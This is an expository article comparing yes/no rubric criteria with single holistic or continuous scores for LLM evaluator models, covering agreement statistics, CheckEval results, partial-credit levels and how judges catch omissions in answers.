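# Yes/no scoring rubrics for training evaluator models, compared with single continuous scores

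## What an evaluator model does and the ways it can score

An evaluator model, which researchers usually call a judge, is a language model or classifier that scores the outputs of other models. It assesses an output, such as a chatbot's reply or a news summary, using instructions about what counts as good. Some teams ask for a single number for the whole output. Others write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and ask for a yes or no on each one with a short reason. They may then train a small evaluator on these answers and reasons, and add up its verdicts to get a score.

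Benchmarks need evaluators when there is no simple answer key. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 yes/no criteria covering 5,000 conversations. Companies also use evaluators to monitor live products. In the setup that Li analyses in *Who Drifted* (2026), a cheap judge scores every interaction, and the team gets an alert when scores fall. Evaluators can also filter training data. For *The Format is the Filter* (2026), Gondara, Novikova and colleagues had judges score 15,406 candidate answers, then trained another model on the best ones. In reinforcement learning, where training makes high-scoring answers more likely, the evaluator's score can serve as the reward. *Judging the Judges* (2026) examines rubric scores used this way.

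Teams want a small evaluator mainly because these jobs take so many calls. Li prices a typical call at $0.00156 for a strong judge and $0.000195 for a cheap one, an eightfold difference. Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, reports on a similar task. Software for home-care agencies makes a yes/no decision, with reasoning, about each caregiver who might take a shift, up to 1,000 decisions at a time. Wang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 11,621 recorded decisions by a hosted OpenAI model, the teacher. The small model cost about a seventh as much as the teacher and took a median of 2.9 seconds per decision, compared with the teacher's 7.1. It matched the recorded decisions in 91.3% of held-out cases. The teacher matched its own earlier decisions in only 72.7% of cases when Wang reran it on 150 of its prompts. Wang replayed stored cases and assumed a fully busy graphics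 processor, so a live service with less traffic would save less.

Classifiers that return only probabilities can be cheaper still, but they don't give written reasons for their judgments. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two of them against three language-model judges, which cost 16 to 357 times as much and took 5 to 350 times as long. Each classifier was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

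A team that runs its own evaluator also controls when the model changes. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) scored 2,377 student essays with 12 hosted models. One upgrade within a model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale, and another model became unavailable partway through the study. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) lists Anthropic's and Google's judges as having no dated snapshot in spring 2026, so users could not pin a version. On a dashboard, an unannounced change of judge looks the same as a change in the product. To tell them apart, Li recommends having the current judge repeatedly re-score a fixed set of human-labelled items, since only a change in the judge can move those scores. *SLMJury* (2026) points out that a local model also keeps the inputs on the team's own network.

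### Two separate choices

Choosing how an evaluator model scores involves two separate decisions, which debates about rubrics and scores often conflate. The first is whether to judge the output as a whole or against separate criteria. The second is whether each judgment is a yes or no, a level on a graded scale such as 1 to 5, or a continuous score that can take any value in a range.

Chen and colleagues treat the size of each item and the form of its answer separately when they discuss evaluation, but their taxonomy of rubrics combines the two in one scale. The scale runs from holistic (a single overall judgement) through analytic (several dimensions, each with its own score) to atomic (minimal yes/no propositions). Moving from analytic to atomic therefore changes both item size and answer form. An experiment that compares a yes/no checklist with one overall number also changes both, so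 if one does better, we can't tell which change was responsible.

Combining the two choices gives six formats, and published systems use all of them. The examples below include *UQLM* (2025), a software package for estimating how far to trust a model's answer, and *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026), which compares models on customer-service replies. One of UQLM's judge templates accepts any value between 0 and 1, while the judge in the customer-service paper rates four qualities of each reply.

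| | Yes/no | Graded | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole output** | Gondara and colleagues: accept or reject a candidate answer | Gondara and colleagues: rate the same answer 1 to 5 | *UQLM*: rate an answer's correctness anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| **Split into criteria** | HealthBench: met or not met, for each physician-written criterion | *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?*: 1 to 5 on each of four qualities | Li: a score from 0 to 1 on each of several rubrics |

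The columns overlap. A model that answers yes or no also assigns a probability to "yes", which a team can use as a soft score instead of the bare verdict. *Judging the Judges* does the same with a 1–5 scale, averaging the levels by their probabilities to get a decimal. By contrast, the *Autorubric* toolkit (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) deliberately leaves out continuous criteria in favour of a short list of options with a number attached to each. It accepts yes/no criteria, ordered levels and unordered categories, and requires a written reason with every verdict.

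Examiners faced this choice long before language models existed. People have complained that essay marking is unreliable since at least 1912, according to *(Re)Articulating Writing Assessment*. Coward (1950), in *The Method of Reading the Foreign Service Examination in English Composition*, compared "atomistic" with "holistic" marking and asked which was more reliable and whether both measured the same abilities. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, then showed how inconsistent uncontrolled marking could be. When 53 readers from six fields graded 300 student papers, 94% of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and the median correlation between readers was 0.31. Reliable procedures for holistic scoring, and for analytic scoring with a separate mark per criterion, date from the 1960s and early 1970s. Language-model evaluation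 has followed a similar path. Chen and colleagues describe a field that relied largely on overall judgements up to about 2023, then moved towards explicit criteria, yes/no checklists such as CheckEval and, more recently, checklists as training rewards.

### One answer scored both ways

Suppose a shop's support assistant has to answer refund questions from a written policy. The policy allows customers to return unused items within 30 days of delivery. They pay the return postage and start the return by selecting "Return item" on the order page. The policy does not cover how long the refund takes. A customer who bought a lamp two weeks ago and has not used it asks whether a refund is still possible and who pays for postage. The assistant replies that there is still time because the limit is 30 days from delivery, that the customer pays the postage, that the money will arrive within three days,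 and that the next step is to select "Return item" on the order page.

The shop's rubric has six yes/no criteria, and an evaluator might record the following.

| Criterion | Verdict | Written reason |
|---|---|---|
| States the correct deadline | Yes | Gives 30 days from delivery, which matches the policy |
| Claims nothing beyond the policy | No | Promises the money within three days; the policy gives no refund time |
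| Answers every part of the question | Yes | Covers both the refund and the postage |
| Gives the next step | Yes | Directs the customer to "Return item" on the order page |
| Does not contradict itself | Yes | No two statements conflict |
| Uses plain language | Yes | Everyday words, no legal terms |

If the shop instead asks for one number between 0 and 1, the evaluator might return 0.85. Both records are reasonable. The single number lets the evaluator weigh one mistake against an otherwise good reply. The shop can see from the table what to fix, and staff can check the "no" against the policy in a few seconds. An invented refund time could count as a minor mistake or as a reason to fail the whole answer, depending on how it is weighted. With the checklist, somebody has to choose that weight openly, whereas the 0.85 doesn't show what weight the evaluator used.

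### Consistency, accuracy and resolution

Consistency is how closely scores agree when the same judge scores an output repeatedly or different judges score it. Accuracy is how closely scores match human judgements or known correct labels. Resolution is the smallest true difference in quality that scores can reliably show.

A score can have one of these without the others. Say a careful human panel rates one refund answer 0.9 and another 0.7.

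- An evaluator that gives 0.3 to everything is perfectly consistent and useless.
- An evaluator that always subtracts 0.4 gives 0.5 and 0.3. It keeps the whole difference between the answers, yet both numbers are wrong.
- One that returns 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 for the better answer over three runs, and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for the other, is right on average, but a single run can put the two in the wrong order.
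- A pass/fail evaluator with its line at 0.6 passes both answers every time. It is consistent, and correct about which answers deserve to pass, and it cannot tell the two apart.

Judges are often consistent without being accurate. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on pairs of answers and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable (a reliability of at least 0.95) but strongly favoured answers in a particular position. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated calls made a judge's essay scores more stable but did not bring them to human-level accuracy. Agreement between different judges is also weak evidence of accuracy. In their study of classifiers, Rao and Callison-Burch found that the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets of graded criteria.

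The number of points on a scale is a poor guide to how finely a judge can distinguish answers. When Gondara and colleagues asked for scores from 0 to 100, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, mostly multiples of five. They used those values unevenly, so the scale was equivalent to about 7 to 12 equally used levels, compared with 3 to 4 for a 1–5 scale. A single accept/reject verdict was coarser still, and with about four candidate answers per prompt, it left a tie for first place in 77–78% of prompts. These results apply to judges that output only their most likely score or verdict; soft scores would break many of the ties.

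### Measuring agreement

Studies of evaluators report several statistics, which can give quite different impressions of the same data. Suppose a person and an evaluator each check whether ten answers about refunds meet the criterion "claims nothing beyond the policy". Both say yes to seven answers and no to one. They disagree on the other two, with the person saying yes to one and the evaluator saying yes to the other.

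Percent agreement is the share of the evaluator's verdicts that match the person's, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its weakness is that an evaluator that always answers yes would also reach 80%, because the person answered yes on eight of the ten.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e that chance would produce if each rater kept the same overall share of yes and no:

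κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In the example, both raters give yes 80% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. The always-yes evaluator gets exactly 0, which means its agreement is no better than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Pooling the twenty verdicts gives 16 yes and 4 no, and two verdicts drawn at random from that pool differ 33.7% of the time. The observed disagreement is 20%, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.337, or about 0.41. For two raters with the same share of yes, alpha and kappa converge as the sample grows. Alpha is useful because it handles any number of raters, missing scores and graded scales. On a graded scale, it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a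 5. *Rating Roulette* (2025) uses alpha to measure agreement between repeated runs of one judge and between different judges.

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the evaluator's F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so the rare verdict counts as much as the common one. The F1 for "no" combines the proportion of the evaluator's "no" verdicts that were right with the proportion of answers deserving a "no" that received one. Here both proportions are one in two, so F1 is 0.50. For "yes" both are seven in eight, so F1 is 0.875.

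| | Evaluator in the example | Always answers yes |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.41 | −0.06 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.44 |

In real data, raw agreement can be much higher than chance-corrected agreement. Norman and colleagues found 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired chatbot answers, but a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance may not explain the whole gap, since their percentage leaves out the pairs that humans called a tie. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

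Chance-corrected figures such as kappa can understate agreement when nearly every label is the same. If two raters both say "yes" to 96 answers out of 100 and disagree on the other four, with each saying "yes" to two of them, agreement is 96% but kappa is slightly below zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports percent agreement beside the corrected statistics. The low kappa is still informative, because such a sample contains no evidence that the evaluator can spot a failure.

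In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) rewrote the rubric clauses on which five judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges (alpha) rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts showed no detectable change.

For graded and continuous scores, researchers often care only about order, which rank correlation measures. Suppose a person ranks three answers a, b, c from best to worst and the evaluator scores them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7. Kendall's tau compares the order of each pair of answers. Two pairs are in the right order and one is reversed, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Spearman's correlation compares each answer's position in the two rankings and gives 0.50.

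Ties complicate this in any comparison involving yes/no verdicts. Gondara and colleagues take the same three answers and a judge that accepts a and b and rejects c. Kendall's tau-a counts the tied pair in the total and gives 0.67. Kendall's tau-b reduces the total to adjust for ties and gives 0.82, even though a team choosing at random between the accepted answers would get the best one only half the time. With one of their judges, the yes/no verdict ranked first of five formats on tau-b and last on tau-a.

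Rank correlation also ignores any constant offset, so a judge that marks every answer too harshly by the same amount still has a perfect correlation. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, also reports the average size of the error and the kappa at the pass mark. Sunkavalli's twelve judges had similar correlations with human essay scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average severity differed by as much as 219 points out of 1,000.

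## Choosing the format: do yes/no questions make judges agree?

Some judges mark more harshly than others because they give the same mistake more weight. Suppose the shop asks two evaluators to grade the refund reply for helpfulness from 1 to 5. They agree about everything the reply got right and wrong, including its invented promise of a refund within three days, but one gives it a 4 and the other a 2.

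Supporters of yes/no criteria say judges disagree about helpfulness because it covers several qualities at once, so each judge has to decide how much the deadline, the next step and the invented promise should count. Judges also have no shared definition of where a 3 ends and a 4 begins, so different models may draw the line in different places. When the question is "Does the reply stick to what the policy says?", a judge doesn't have to weigh different qualities and only has to draw one line, between yes and no. That line can still be vague, for example when the criterion is "plain language".

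Research on human raters gives limited support to the idea that yes/no questions make judges agree more. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people rated text more consistently on fine-grained or continuous scales than on coarse or yes/no ones. For language models, the most direct evidence in favour of yes/no questions comes from *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024).

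### How CheckEval works

CheckEval replaces each broad grade with a list of yes/no questions to which "yes" always means better. People first divide each dimension that a benchmark defines into sub-dimensions. Those for fluency include formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. Lee and colleagues had people do this step because models tended to depart from the benchmark's definitions, for example by confusing coherence with fluency.

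People then write a few seed questions, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" GPT-4o expands these in two ways. Diversification adds questions about another side of the same quality (are all the sentences complete?), while elaboration adds questions about a detail (are proper nouns spelled correctly?). Finally, the model removes any question that duplicates another, falls outside the dimension's definition or could get a "yes" for a worse text. The score is the share of "yes" answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75. When the researchers learned weights from human ratings instead of counting every question equally, two judges improved slightly and the other ten got slightly worse.

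The tests of the method used two benchmarks. SummEval has 1,600 summaries with human grades from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Topical-Chat has chatbot replies, which people graded for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness. The 15 seed questions for SummEval were expanded to 113, and the 18 for Topical-Chat to 105. Human reviewers would have cut one or two more questions per dimension, mostly near-duplicates, but cutting them made almost no difference to the results.

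The researchers compared CheckEval with two methods that use graded scales. G-Eval gives the judge a set of evaluation steps and asks for a grade on each dimension. SEEval also asks for a short explanation before the grade. The judges were nine open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters and three versions of GPT-4. These models all date from about 2024, and stronger ones might agree better on grades.

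### Agreement and accuracy

Lee and colleagues measured agreement between judges with Krippendorff's alpha and with Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for more than two raters.

| Judges and method | SummEval, alpha | SummEval, kappa | Topical-Chat, alpha | Topical-Chat, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12, CheckEval | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| All 12, G-Eval | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| All 12, SEEval | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
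| 7–9 billion parameters, CheckEval | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 7–9 billion parameters, G-Eval | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 7–9 billion parameters, SEEval | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The main result is that alpha rose from 0.09 to 0.48 on SummEval. The three largest open models did better, reaching 0.67 on both benchmarks. Small models, which a team might want to run cheaply, reached only 0.24 on SummEval, so a checklist alone did not make them interchangeable. Most of their agreement came from relevance, where kappa was 0.67, compared with 0.17 for fluency, 0.08 for coherence and 0.02 for consistency. These models had no special training as evaluators, so the figures show where a team would start from.

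Checklist scores also followed human ratings more closely. Averaged over the 12 judges, their Spearman correlation with human ratings on SummEval was 0.48, against 0.40 for G-Eval and 0.41 for SEEval. On Topical-Chat it was 0.55, against 0.48 for both. Much of the gain came from judges that did badly with a graded prompt. On SummEval, Mistral-Small rose from 0.18 under G-Eval to 0.45, and GPT-4o from 0.32 to 0.50. Mistral-Large and GPT-4 Turbo, the two best judges under G-Eval, gained only 0.03 and 0.01, so a team whose judge already grades well has less accuracy to gain.

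Judges can agree with one another about relevance without scoring it accurately. The three largest open models had a kappa of 0.88 with one another on the relevance questions. Three people who answered the same questions about 100 summaries reached only 0.53, and the kappa for the people and models together was 0.49. The models interpreted the questions similarly to one another but somewhat differently from the people. For 9 of the 12 judges, G-Eval's single relevance grade correlated better with human ratings than the 26-question checklist did.

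Judges can also agree because of the instructions they are given. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six judges check whether AI agents had called the right software tools in the right order. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict 79.1% of the time on average when they had an answer key and 92.6% of the time when they didn't. Kappa was also higher without the key, at 0.56 compared with 0.42. Verma and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the prompt used without the key, which told judges to give full marks by default.

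### What produced the gain in CheckEval?

A checklist changes both the size of each question and the form of the answer. The agreement figures are also harder to compare than they appear in the table, because Lee and colleagues do not state whether they measured agreement on individual answers or on summed scores. Individual answers seem more likely, since CheckEval's alpha and kappa are almost identical in every row, as expected for a large set of yes/no answers. Summed scores could take dozens of values, so two judges would seldom match exactly, and a kappa as high as 0.67 would be surprising.

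Users of a checklist usually act on the summed score, and agreement on individual answers can overstate how well judges agree about quality. For example, suppose every judge answers "yes" to one question for all ten summaries and "no" to a second question for all ten. The pooled answers give a perfect kappa of 1, but no judge has distinguished one summary from another. Some of CheckEval's agreement could be of this kind if the researchers pooled the questions within each dimension.

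The alpha values for the graded methods also have a problem. As a control, the researchers converted G-Eval's grades into two levels, once counting the middle grade as low and once as high. Alpha and kappa should then be nearly equal, as they are for CheckEval, but for the large models on Topical-Chat, alpha was 0.009 and kappa was about 0.575. Complete two-level data cannot produce such a large gap, so missing scores or a difference in the calculation probably lowered alpha. Kappa is the safer measure for comparing the methods, and CheckEval's lead is smaller when measured by kappa.

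| Kappa, all 12 judges | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| G-Eval, original grades | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| G-Eval, grades reduced to two levels | 0.28 | 0.38–0.39 |
| CheckEval | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Reducing the number of levels closed about a third of the gap on SummEval and somewhat more on Topical-Chat. For two groups of judges on Topical-Chat, it left no clear gap. The small models had a kappa of about 0.17 with either method, and each method's three most accurate judges had a kappa of 0.58 with two-level grades and 0.57 with CheckEval. Lee and colleagues conclude that the answer format does not explain the whole difference. That is right for SummEval, but on Topical-Chat the remaining advantage depends on the judges.

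Converting grades afterwards is also different from asking a yes/no question in the first place. A third benchmark, QAGS, comes closer to testing the latter, because there G-Eval itself answers a single yes/no question about whether a summary is factually consistent with its source. Splitting this question into a checklist raised kappa over all judges from 0.36 to 0.41 on one set of news summaries and from 0.29 to 0.34 on another. The large open models gained much more, from 0.33 to 0.64 on the first set and from 0.38 to 0.52 on the second. Splitting the question therefore seems to help even when the answers are yes/no in both cases, and it seems to help capable models most.

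The length of the checklist mattered less. With the seed questions alone, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.46 on SummEval and 0.53 on Topical-Chat. The full lists raised these to 0.48 and 0.55. On SummEval, going from four grades to 15 questions improved the correlation by 0.06, and adding another 98 questions improved it by 0.02. The researchers report no agreement figures for the short lists, so we don't know whether 15 questions would also have made the judges agree.

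One experiment tested whether CheckEval won simply because it used more computation. Mistral-Large graded each Topical-Chat reply three times under G-Eval, and averaging the grades left the correlations almost unchanged. The test was weak because three grades are far fewer than CheckEval's 105 answers, and the two methods were already nearly level with this judge, with Spearman correlations of 0.639 and 0.645. The experiment also measured only correlation with people, so it doesn't show whether averaging several grades would bring different judges closer together.

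In a different kind of task, tool use, Verma and colleagues found that separate criteria brought a judge's scores closer to those of a programmed checker in most comparisons. They compared a free-form prompt with one that had a separate rubric for each of four aspects of tool use, and both prompts included the answer key. When Qwen3-32B judged the output of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the structured prompt brought its scores 4.8 to 6.5 points closer to the checker's. With a different judge and a weaker agent, the structured prompt was 3.9 points better on easy tasks and 2.4 points better on medium ones, but 0.8 points worse on hard ones.

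### Yes/no questions for human raters

Mallinar and colleagues (2025) tried a similar approach with people in *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models*. They replaced graded questions about answers on metabolic health with a larger number of narrow yes/no questions, which they call precise Boolean rubrics. An adaptive version keeps only the questions that apply to each case. Experts and non-experts agreed more when using this version than when using a graded scale, and so did automated judges. Rating also took about half as long.

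The shorter rating time depends on using a shorter list of questions. In the study by Lee and colleagues, each human annotator had to answer about 2,000 yes/no questions to cover 20 summaries. Few teams could collect labels like that at scale. Like CheckEval, the health rubrics change both how much each question covers and how it is answered, so the results don't show that a yes/no answer is better than a grade for the same question.

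### Does the range of the scale matter?

Li and colleagues asked the same question on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items from six benchmarks. The researchers compared the average human score with the average model score using the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters agree on each item's score. Unlike a rank correlation, it falls if one rater always marks higher. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

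This result doesn't show that coarse scales improve agreement. Raters could give fractional scores on every scale, such as 3.7 on the 0–5 scale, and the study had no yes/no condition. The 0–100 scale also came a close second, but 0–10 should have beaten it if fewer options made people and models agree.

The dip at 0–10 may partly reflect who did the rating. The six men in the panel were less consistent with one another on that scale (0.836) than on 0–5 (0.904) or 0–100 (0.898), while the six women were about equally consistent on all three. The best scale also varied by task: 0–10 for MT-Bench's open-ended answers, 0–100 for judging how similar two sentences are, and 0–5 for the other four benchmarks. The 0–5 scale is a reasonable default for a team that wants grades, but its lead of 0.013 over 0–100 is too small to justify rebuilding an evaluator that already works.

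The same study has stronger evidence that grades lack a fixed meaning. If they had one, a model that gives an answer 3 out of 5 would also give it 6 out of 10 and 60 out of 100. The models came close to this on toxicity judgements, with an average intraclass correlation of 0.95 across the three scales. On MT-Bench, the average was 0.74, and Mistral-7B's correlation was only 0.48. Averaging the six models' scores did not make them very reliable on broad questions. On the 0–5 scale, the panel's reliability was 0.96 for toxicity but 0.57 for SummEval and 0.63 for MT-Bench. The human panel's reliability was 0.93 for SummEval and 0.90 for MT-Bench, though it averaged scores from twice as many raters.

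These results partly fit the case for checklists, since models agree least when one grade has to cover several qualities. They also show that a graded scale can work well for a narrow, well-defined question.

### Should there be a middle answer?

Yes/no questions are hard to answer when a response only partly meets a criterion. For example, if the support assistant tells the customer that the limit is 30 days but leaves out that the period starts at delivery, it is unclear whether it has stated the correct deadline. Lee and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in longer texts, where the first half may be clear and the second half confused. They also found a version of it in short texts. The groundedness checklist often gave poor Topical-Chat replies uniformly low scores, so it could not separate bad replies from very bad ones. G-Eval did better on these replies. An obvious remedy is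 to add a third verdict for partial success.

In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined this with long reports from "deep research" agents, which search the web and write up what they find. Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research tasks, and three judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The researchers compared these verdicts with those of nine human experts on 303 reports. Agreement, measured by macro-F1, was 0.53 to 0.57 with three levels and 0.72 to 0.76 with two, a difference they put at about 20 points. They concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the scores more discriminating.

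Their figures don't establish this. To get the two-level results, Sharma and colleagues counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". Merging two levels in this way can raise macro-F1 a great deal even if nobody changes a single verdict. Suppose a person and an evaluator each judge the same 100 criteria:

| | Evaluator: satisfied | Evaluator: partial | Evaluator: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
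| **Person: satisfied** | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| **Person: partial** | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| **Person: not satisfied** | 3 | 4 | 13 |

The F1 scores are 0.83 for "satisfied", 0.40 for "partial" and 0.65 for "not satisfied", so macro-F1 is 0.63. Merging "partial" and "not satisfied" into "no" raises macro-F1 by 16 points to 0.79, with F1 scores of 0.83 for "yes" and 0.75 for "no", even though the underlying verdicts are the same. Merging also raises the macro-F1 of an evaluator that guesses at random, but uses each verdict as often as the person does, from about 0.33 to 0.50.

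A fair test would run the judge twice, once with two options and once with three, and compare both sets of verdicts using a measure that accounts for chance. The middle level in this study may also have been unnecessarily hard to use. The judge's instructions call a criterion partially satisfied when the document is "missing important aspects" and unsatisfied when "key elements" are missing, so a report that leaves out one important point fits both descriptions.

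Partial credit raised the agents' scores by 6 to 8 points but didn't change their order. The wording of the criteria had a larger effect on the judges. When the researchers had a model rewrite each criterion at greater length, macro-F1 on the two-level verdicts fell by about 20 points.

Verma and colleagues recommend keeping the middle level, 0.5. Their judges scored each aspect of tool use as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers compared these scores with those of the programmed checker. When they converted the judges' scores to two levels, the new ranking of the judges had a correlation of only 0.03 with the original. They took this as a sign that the 0.5 scores carried useful information.

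The conversion itself caused much of this change. When a judge gave 0.5, the researchers changed it to 0 if the checker's score was below 0.5 and to 1 otherwise, so every 0.5 counted as correct. The judges that gave 0.5 most often gained the most. GPT-5.4 gave it for 28.2% of its verdicts and rose by 11.9 points, while GPT-OSS-20B gave it for 26.5% and rose by 13.0. QwQ-32B, the best judge on the original scale, gave it for 15.2% and rose by only 7.1. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion inflates the scores of judges that hedge, but it also means the results can't show how judges would score if they had to choose 0 or 1 themselves.

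Their data do allow a simpler check, because they report how often two pairs of judges gave each combination of verdicts. Dropping the middle level brings at most a modest gain in agreement for these pairs, even though about 95% or more of their disagreements involved a 0.5. For QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, the pair that agreed most, kappa was 0.61 with three levels. It rises to 0.67 if every 0.5 is counted as 0 and falls to 0.47 if every 0.5 is counted as 1. For the pair that agreed least, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B, either choice changes kappa by less than 0.1. Whether borderline cases count as 0 or 1 matters as much here as the number of levels.

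Part of the difficulty is that a middle verdict can mean either that the output met part of the criterion or that the judge is unsure whether it met the criterion at all. If the support assistant gives the 30-day limit but doesn't say when the period starts, the evaluator can be certain that the answer is incomplete. The shop can split the criterion into one question about the length of the period and another about when it starts, or it can keep a middle level and define it as "gives 30 days but not the starting point", which leaves much less room for interpretation than "partially satisfied". Judges need a separate way to record uncertainty, such as a "cannot tell" option or a soft score. Otherwise, an evaluator trained on the labels would learn to treat incomplete answers and hard-to-judge ones the same way.

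## Choosing the format: when one overall judgement is more accurate

Agreement between judges is strong evidence of accuracy only if they make their mistakes independently, and language models often make the same ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges (five open models with two prompts each) choose the better answer in 1,133 pairs with known winners. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

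n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average error correlation. For this panel, the result is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, so a unanimous vote of ten judges provides roughly as much evidence as a unanimous vote of three or four independent ones.

Better judges shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of a 400-pair subset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and by the formula, the three are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They were giving overall preferences, so checklists did not cause these shared errors. A shared checklist could add to them, because every judge using it would miss whatever it leaves out. Judges can also share a standard that experts reject. On a 50-item sample in *Evaluating medical AI under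 missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of the two clinicians.

### What a checklist can miss

A yes/no rubric measures only what its criteria cover. Suppose another customer wants to return a lamp and doesn't say whether it is unused. The assistant gives the correct deadline, explains the postage and points to "Return item", but leaves out the rule that only unused items qualify. The reply passes all six of the shop's criteria because none covers conditions. An experienced member of staff who read the whole reply would probably notice the omission, but a language model might not. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), one judge with no stated criteria passed every report that left out a finding.

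Adding up verdicts also treats each quality as independent of the others. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that the shop pays the postage, a clear next step makes the mistake worse, because the customer is more likely to act on it. The checklist still gives a point for the next step. A team can write special rules for such combinations, but only for those it anticipates.

A single yes or no is also awkward for a long output that is clear in one part and confused in another. An overall score can fall in between, but it doesn't show which part was weak. Asking a yes/no question about each part keeps that information but requires more verdicts.

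### Checking an answer for omissions

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, measured how much omissions matter. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. The judges worked in four ways:

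- **Holistic:** weigh correctness, completeness and unsupported detail together, without listing claims.
- **Splitting the answer:** list the claims in the candidate and check each against the reference.
- **Splitting the reference:** list the claims in the reference and check whether the candidate covers each.
- **Splitting both:** make and check both lists.

Zhang matched the prompts closely, giving each method a single call, the same inputs in the same layout and instructions of similar detail. Computation still varied because some methods produced longer lists.

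The test used 200 questions from each of three datasets, with two candidates per question. One candidate copied the reference word for word. In TruthfulQA, whose questions people often answer wrongly, the other candidate was an incorrect answer, typically a common misconception. The remaining datasets were ASQA, which has ambiguous questions with several correct answers, and QAMPARI, where the answer is a list. In both, the other candidate contained only the first half of the expected answers.

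| Accuracy on ASQA | Splitting the answer | Holistic | Splitting both | Splitting the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.75% | 85.00% | 90.00% | 97.50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.50% | 81.00% | not run | not run |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.50% | 72.00% | 80.25% | 93.25% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.00% | 69.75% | 75.50% | 86.75% |

For all four judges, the holistic prompt beat splitting the answer by 7.25 to 15.5 points on ASQA and by 1.75 to 7 points on QAMPARI. It also used fewer tokens on both datasets. On TruthfulQA, splitting the answer did better by 0.5 to 3.25 points, but that lead was statistically significant only for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet.

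The ASQA gap came from the half-answers. In one case, the reference covered both the passage and the ratification of the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution, but the candidate gave only the ratification date. A judge that splits the answer into claims lists one claim, finds it in the reference and misses the omission. With this method, GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the half-answers as partial, and Gemini Flash Lite 12.5%. A judge that always answered "supported" would have scored 50% on ASQA, not far below these two. The same method works well on TruthfulQA, probably because a misconception appears in the list as a claim that contradicts the reference.

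Splitting the reference gives the judge a list of what the answer should contain. Recognition of half-answers rose from 55.5% to 95% for Opus, from 16% to 87% for GPT-4.1 and from 12.5% to 74.5% for Gemini Flash Lite, using 28–29% more tokens than the holistic prompt. Splitting both used 71–74% more tokens and recognised fewer half-answers than splitting the reference alone (80%, 61% and 52%), so the extra list seems to have made the judges less accurate. On QAMPARI, the holistic prompt and splitting the reference were both almost perfect, and the holistic prompt used far fewer tokens.

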